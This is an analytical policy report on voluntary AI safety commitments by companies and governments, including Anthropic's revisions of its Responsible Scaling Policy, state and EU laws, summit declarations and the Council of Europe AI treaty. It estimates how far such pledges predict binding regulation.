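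Fewer companies kept the promise about intolerable risks. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. So 60% of the companies published a framework, but only 30% published one with every element the pledge seemed to require.

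Companies may be less likely to keep promises that the public cannot check. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Less than six months had passed, so some may just have been slow.

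### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to stop if it could build a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

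| Version | Date | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | To require safeguards as before, but with the option of lowering them if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | To pause training of models that needed stronger security until it was in place, with interim measures for existing models |
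| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay highly capable models if it had a clear lead, or if its rivals had strong safeguards and its own were weaker |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. In version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

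Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its test results were ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about safety, and that no single company could provide some of the security that more dangerous models would need. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

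The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the company had changed its view of how governments and rivals would respond. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar rules and that governments would step in by the time it reached the more demanding thresholds. By its own account, other companies partly adopted such rules, but governments mostly did not step in.

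Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not follow. But he accepted that the company was responsible for giving a stronger impression. A reader commenting on the same piece recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Anyone who relied on what they said would have overestimated how likely the promise was to last.

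Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy but became more positive. Their main worry was that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

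The earlier versions of the policy affected the company's behavior, at least by its own account. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. On its page about the policy, it also reported four minor lapses in the first year, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. Also in May 2025, however, Anthropic removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from its security standard. It argued that the relevant harms would not come about through such thefts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

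Anthropic met the safeguards it could manage and rewrote the policy before the more demanding ones were due, as one would expect if a promise constrains a company only while it is moderately hard to keep. States that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give six months' notice, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval and could publish the new version on the day it took effect.

The new promise to delay is also harder to check. It depends on whether Anthropic judges that it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that its competitors are safe. The company concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell. The promise is in principle reciprocal, like the one that kept the United States and the Soviet Union within the SALT II limits, but those countries could count each other's missiles.

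In return, Anthropic took on duties that outsiders can check more easily. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, two of which it had met by April 2026. It also promised an outside review of reports that cover very capable models and leave out important information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report, but allows it to show the full report to 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

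### Which promises became legal duties

California lawmakers made the first major attempt to turn such promises into law when they passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, as does New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

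The European Union's AI Act instead places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 spells out how to meet them. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

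| Pledged practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Adopt one before putting a model on the market |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Describe the thresholds and how the company assesses them | Describe the tests in detail | Set measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model has not reached |
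| Share information about risks | Report incidents within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Halt if the risk is too high | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

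The rules resemble the companies' frameworks closely enough to suggest that lawmakers borrowed from them. METR matches clauses in SB 53 and the European code to the corresponding parts of company frameworks, and Williams and Freund regard the frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic makes a similar but more modest claim, that the principles behind its policy helped inform the rules. It has an interest in taking credit, but the outside accounts support its claim.

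The pledges probably influenced the form of the laws more than the decision to pass them. European lawmakers were already working on duties for general-purpose models before the companies made their pledges at the White House in July 2023. In China, some binding rules came first. Public chatbots have had to undergo security assessments since August 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models before release. That pledge went beyond the existing rules in places, for instance by committing the companies to testing throughout a model's life.

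SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but says little about what the framework must promise. A false statement or a broken rule can now lead to a fine. However, the company writes the rules and can weaken them later if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause nearly two months after SB 53 took effect.

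### Whether the signers supported the laws

If pledges predicted support for binding rules, the companies that promised the most should have backed the bills. The table shows the main companies' public positions on those bills. All seven made the Seoul pledge, and all but xAI made the White House pledge. A dash means the company took no prominent position in its own name.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | European code (2025) |
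|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Supported it when it became law | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Urged the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, then welcomed the law | Supported it when it became law | Signed |
| Google | Asked for major changes | – | – | Signed |
| Microsoft | Asked for major changes | – | – | Signed |
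| Amazon | – | – | – | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | – | Refused |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | – | – | Signed the safety chapter only |

The pledges did not predict these positions. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 after pledging, both to the White House and at the Seoul summit, to test their models for severe risks. Musk, whose company had made only the Seoul pledge, supported the bill. All seven companies had made the Seoul pledge, so it cannot help predict which position each would take. Its likelihood ratio within the group is 1, as is that of the cyber norms among states.

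A company that opposed one bill could still support a milder one. SB 1047 would have exposed companies to lawsuits over harm, while SB 53 mostly required them to publish and follow policies that many already had. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states, but it later welcomed two state laws. A company's support for a law that matches its existing practice is weak evidence that it would accept one that required it to change.

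The dashes also leave out some opposition, because trade associations lobbied against both California bills. A company can let an association object on its behalf without objecting publicly itself, so its silence doesn't show that it accepted a bill.

The European code allows a slightly larger test because it has a list of signatories. For the 20 companies that made the Seoul pledge, the table compares which had published a safety framework by December 2025 with which had signed the code by August 2025. It counts xAI as a signatory.

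| | Signed the code | Did not sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Did not publish one | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Of the companies that signed the code, 78% had published a framework, compared with 45% of those that did not sign, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Keeping the Seoul promise therefore seems to be modest evidence that a company would sign, but the difference nearly disappears among the 13 North American and European companies, where the shares are 78% and 75% and the ratio is about 1. The other seven companies, none of which signed, come from Asia or the Gulf, where the European market may matter less. There is no sign here that a framework helps predict whether a company will sign once its location is known, though with so few companies, one more signature could change the result.

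Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements for any model it offers in Europe. Its refusal shows that it objected to this way of meeting them, and perhaps that it was willing to accept more legal risk to keep its freedom of action.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published new voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six companies behind them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (December reports name SpaceX, which now owns xAI.) Amazon and Microsoft made both earlier pledges but are not among the six.

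The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and board oversight. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

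At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalty for missing the deadline. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

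The deadlines make this pledge easier to check than the 2023 one, which had none. By January anyone should be able to ask whether a company has an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit is any good. Each company hires its own auditor, and four weeks is not long to find one. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it observed that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for outside reviews of its risk reports. It decided that its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on its approval for their income.

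Much will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish. If their findings stay private, outsiders will be unable to tell a company that did little from one that did more but didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the 2023 commitments. Even one public report in which an auditor criticised its client would be better evidence than six announcements that a company had hired an auditor.

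### Drafts of law or a way to delay it

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as drafts of future law. A company tries out a practice, others copy it, and lawmakers then require what has proved workable. Safety frameworks followed this course from Anthropic's first version in September 2023 to SB 53 in September 2025. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them. The 2026 accord may also become binding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

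Critics suspect that companies and governments use pledges to put off binding rules. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". OpenAI was more explicit in March 2025, when it proposed that companies which cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should receive relief from state AI laws, so that voluntary commitments would replace those laws instead of leading to them.

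Federal policy in 2026 gives the critics more reason for suspicion. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for companies to share advanced models with the government, but Newsday reported that sharing would be voluntary. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the order might endanger the American lead over China. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Overriding the state laws would generally take an act of Congress, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

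Both accounts fit part of the record. Company pledges supplied the text for laws in California and New York, but lawmakers adopted the parts that companies found easiest to accept. The duty to publish a framework became law, but the promise to stop at an intolerable risk was adopted only in the European code, in a looser form. In California, the stronger bill, SB 1047, failed, and one closer to existing practice passed. The pledges may have made a modest law easier to pass and a strict one harder, although Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 even without them.

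Federal legislation could settle part of the argument. Congress was already working on guardrails for frontier AI in September 2026, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its own plans for oversight. A law requiring outside audits would support the view that pledges are drafts of later laws, while the critics would have a stronger case if Congress overrode the state laws and left the accord voluntary.

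The companies' response to such a bill will be better evidence of their intentions than the accord is. A company that intends to keep an independent auditor loses little if the law requires one, and gains if its rivals must hire one too. A company that opposes the requirement may have reasonable objections to the details, but it should be able to name the changes that would win its support, as Anthropic did with SB 1047.

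## Government declarations on frontier AI

Governments endorsed declarations on AI at four summits between 2023 and 2026, first at Bletchley Park in Britain and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the texts is binding or calls for a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, does have a binding treaty on AI, but it barely covers the development of frontier models. There is therefore very little binding cooperation to compare the many endorsements with.

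### Seven governments at four summits

The table shows which texts seven governments endorsed. The Seoul summit produced several, and the two shown here had different supporters.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, safety science, May 2024 | Seoul, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
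| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. Ten of the 28 and the EU also backed a narrower text on testing frontier models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Six months later the same ten and the EU, but none of the other 18 countries, endorsed another narrow text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China and India endorsed neither of the narrower texts, but these were meetings of a selected group of governments, so their absence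 may not mean that they refused.

The ministers' statement at Seoul is better evidence about China. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the 27 countries that agreed, along with the EU. Twenty-five of those countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed Bletchley but not the Seoul statement. Ireland may have sent no minister, since it is unlikely to have turned against AI safety in six months.

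More than 50 countries, including India and China, endorsed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025). All seven governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Some headlines reported that 88 nations had endorsed it, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, which ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) identifies as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

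### How the texts changed

At Bletchley, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that people might fail to control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies to address them, but added that national approaches could differ. They only encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

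In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers went further, agreeing to work together on thresholds at which the risk from a model would count as severe, for example if the model could evade human oversight. The statement's title also shows the agenda widening.

The Paris text is Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The copy released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives priority to bridging digital divides, progress on the UN's development goals and open models rather than to safety, which appears in a list of desirable qualities. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, which include wider access to AI resources and training people, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One pillar covers security and trust, and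 Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the text.

A government could therefore refuse a later text without having changed its mind about the earlier ones. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, for example, should not be read as a retreat from Bletchley. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States refused because it feared more rules, and Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The table does not distinguish between these reasons.

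China's endorsements in Paris and New Delhi do not show that it came to accept the work on thresholds it had declined in Seoul, because neither text included that work. The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi text a year after refusing the one in Paris, so the change of president does not explain the whole American record. The administration conceded little by endorsing the text, and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

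The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 89 while the declarations' demands on frontier developers grew progressively weaker. Part of the growth came from inviting more countries, so it doesn't clearly show that weaker texts attract more support, though it fits the pattern in the votes on autonomous weapons.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Most of what governments promised at the summits is too vague to check. The table lists the main exceptions.

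| Promise | Made at | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley | The Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| A scientific report on advanced AI | Bletchley | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Create or expand safety institutes, and link them | Seoul | New institutes in several countries, and a network that first met in November 2024 |
| Work on shared thresholds for severe risk | Seoul | No thresholds in the Paris or New Delhi texts |

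The scientific report is the clearest success. Governments at Bletchley asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and a large international group of experts has produced two full editions. The report summarises the evidence on what advanced models can do and how they might cause harm. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments with very different policies to support.

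Safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments supported efforts to "create or expand" these institutes. Britain and the United States had announced theirs around the time of Bletchley, and Japan opened one in February 2024, so the Seoul declaration cannot have caused any of these. South Korea and Canada opened institutes in November 2024, but Canada had announced the funding in April, before the summit. The declaration most likely influenced South Korea's institute, though South Korea had its own reasons to act as the summit's host.

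A government can also keep an institute but change its purpose. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models, so neither government broke its promise, but a count of institutes would not show the change in emphasis.

Governments kept the promises that required some money and staff, but they dropped the promise of shared thresholds, which mattered most for limiting frontier AI and could have restricted their companies. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals ready to discuss by the Paris summit. A shared threshold would have given outsiders a standard for judging when a model was too dangerous to release, and it might have embarrassed a government whose companies crossed it. Companies still set their own thresholds,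 in safety frameworks that they can rewrite.

Some governments passed binding rules at home. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The European Union's AI Act covers the six Bletchley countries that are EU members, but European lawmakers had been working on it since 2021. China had rules on public chatbots before Bletchley. These dates give little reason to think that endorsing the Bletchley Declaration led many governments to regulate.

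### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty in its field. Its parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, for instance by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain about decisions that seriously affect them.

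The treaty had 21 signatories as of October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Only the EU has ratified it, at a ceremony in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). Because the EU is not a member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

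Seven of the 28 Bletchley countries have signed the treaty: Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. None has ratified it. The signing rate of 25% and the ratification rate of zero are both misleading because most of the other countries either could not sign or left it to the EU to join. Until the treaty takes effect, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 other states that took part in the negotiations can sign it. This excludes 13 Bletchley countries, including China, India and South Korea. Six more, including France, are EU members that will be bound under EU law when the EU joins.

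A fairer comparison leaves out EU members and covers only the 30 other states that could have signed:

| | Signed | Did not sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed at Bletchley | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not endorse | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Among these states, 78% of the Bletchley endorsers signed, compared with 62% of the rest. Endorsers make up 35% of signatories and 20% of non-signatories, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.75. The ratio would be about 3 across all 197 states, but much of that comes from counting states that were not allowed to sign.

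Even the ratio of 1.75 is very fragile. The two endorsers that did not sign are Australia and Türkiye. The ratio would be 3.4 if Türkiye had signed, and 1.2 if Ukraine had not. Governments had been negotiating the treaty since 2022, so it did not result from Bletchley. The signatories may just have been governments that were already inclined to take part in international work on AI.

### Why joining the convention says little about frontier AI

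The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. A party can either apply the treaty's main duties to other private companies or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", which leaves it much more discretion. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

By October 2026, only three signatories had declared how they would apply the treaty to private companies. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU promised the same, but will do so mainly through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures instead. The United States and Britain, where several leading frontier companies work, had made no declaration, so their signatures do not show how they would treat those companies.

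Norway did not attend the Bletchley summit, but its declaration is better evidence of willingness to impose binding rules on companies than any endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration. It is still fairly weak evidence, because Norway has no leading frontier developer that could object.

National security is a bigger gap. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A government could therefore join and still use a frontier model for cyber operations or intelligence work without applying the treaty's rules.

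The treaty also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters most for frontier AI, because some proposed limits apply to training a model or using it inside the company that built it. The treaty does not cap computing power, forbid specific capabilities or require developers to stop training, so a government could ratify it and comply with it while letting its companies build models as powerful as they liked.

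The treaty is still useful because it covers matters such as discrimination in public services, which the summit texts mostly left to national policy. But a state can accept its duties about how people use AI and hold any position on limiting frontier development. The American signature is even weaker evidence, because the Biden administration signed in September 2024, four months before Donald Trump returned to office.

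### Where governments stand on a binding agreement

The American position is the clearest. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow anything "to control and stifle" the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation. The first version would also cover domestic law, but in both the president opposes a binding international agreement that would restrict AI.

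China sounds more willing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither statement commits China to limiting its own developers. Xi also risks little by asking for common rules while the American president rejects them, just as Russia risks little with its proposed cyber treaty. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be far better evidence of China's willingness.

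On paper, India's position is closer to China's than to America's. India and China both belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies whose leaders have stated that global governance of AI should respect sovereignty and operate under the UN Charter and national regulatory frameworks. This wording leaves room for a UN agreement, but a government could also cite it to keep inspectors out. France, Japan and South Korea endorsed every text in the table, and Britain endorsed all but one. None of those texts calls for a treaty, so the endorsements don't show whether these four countries would support one.

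### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most important AI companies, have also begun to talk directly. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the introduction to DigiChina's collection of expert views, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. In July Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda when Xi visited Washington. It also reported that Chinese commentators thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race.

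Officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before the visit, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. At the September summit, the two leaders agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Some experts still thought the steps were important because working groups could stop problems from escalating.

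The U.S. and Chinese governments described the agreement almost identically but used different names for its subject. Both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and China "in" November. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

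When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence". Xiong's account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Days earlier, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The United States is therefore discussing shared risks with China while trying to slow it down. The two aims are compatible, since rivals most need a way to prevent accidents, but trying to slow China down makes mutual limits harder to reach.

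A hotline for AI incidents doesn't limit what either side builds. The Cold War is a rough precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests two months later, but they did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972. By then each side could count the other's missiles from space. Governments today have no comparably easy way to see what a rival's AI developers are training, so an AI hotline could exist for a long time without leading to limits.

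The channel between Washington and Beijing still deserves closer attention than the summit declarations, because the Outer Space Treaty also depended on an understanding between the two leading powers. If the two governments start reporting real incidents to each other, each will give up some secrecy, which no government had to do at Bletchley.

### What a Bletchley endorsement was worth

All 28 countries represented at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, so endorsement doesn't help predict which of them will go on to binding cooperation. The same is true of acceptance of the cyber norms. Britain invited countries that it thought mattered for AI, so an invitation is mostly evidence of Britain's priorities and the guest's importance.

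Of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration, 25 also joined the ministers' statement six months later. But few other countries took part in that meeting, so there is no proper comparison group. Countries also found it much easier to agree to work on thresholds than to set any. For the Council of Europe treaty, the odds ratio of 1.75 would raise an eligible state's chance of signing from 67% to 78%. That gain is modest and based on only nine endorsers, and the treaty barely affects frontier development.

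No binding agreement to limit frontier AI development exists, so the most important outcome, whether governments join one, cannot be tested. Suppose that in November 2023 an observer gave a government a 10% chance of ratifying such an agreement within ten years. Attendance and endorsement might have been slightly more common among governments that would eventually join, because those governments were more interested in the subject. Even a generous likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate only to about 14%.

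Changes of government reduce even that small gain. Of the seven governments in the first table, those of the United States, Britain and South Korea have since passed to another party. An observer who expected a 43% chance of such a change (three in seven) and treated the old endorsement as no evidence about the new government would have lowered the estimate to about 12%. Within 15 months, the United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, signed the Council of Europe treaty, changed president and refused to sign the Paris statement.

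Only three years have passed since Bletchley, and the nuclear ban took twice that long to get from pledge to treaty in force. Some Bletchley countries may still support limits on frontier AI, particularly if an accident changes their view of the risk. For now, a government's 2023 endorsement is best treated as a record that it acknowledged the danger of catastrophic harm, which critics can quote back to it. The endorsement should raise the estimated probability that the government will accept binding limits by only a percentage point or two.
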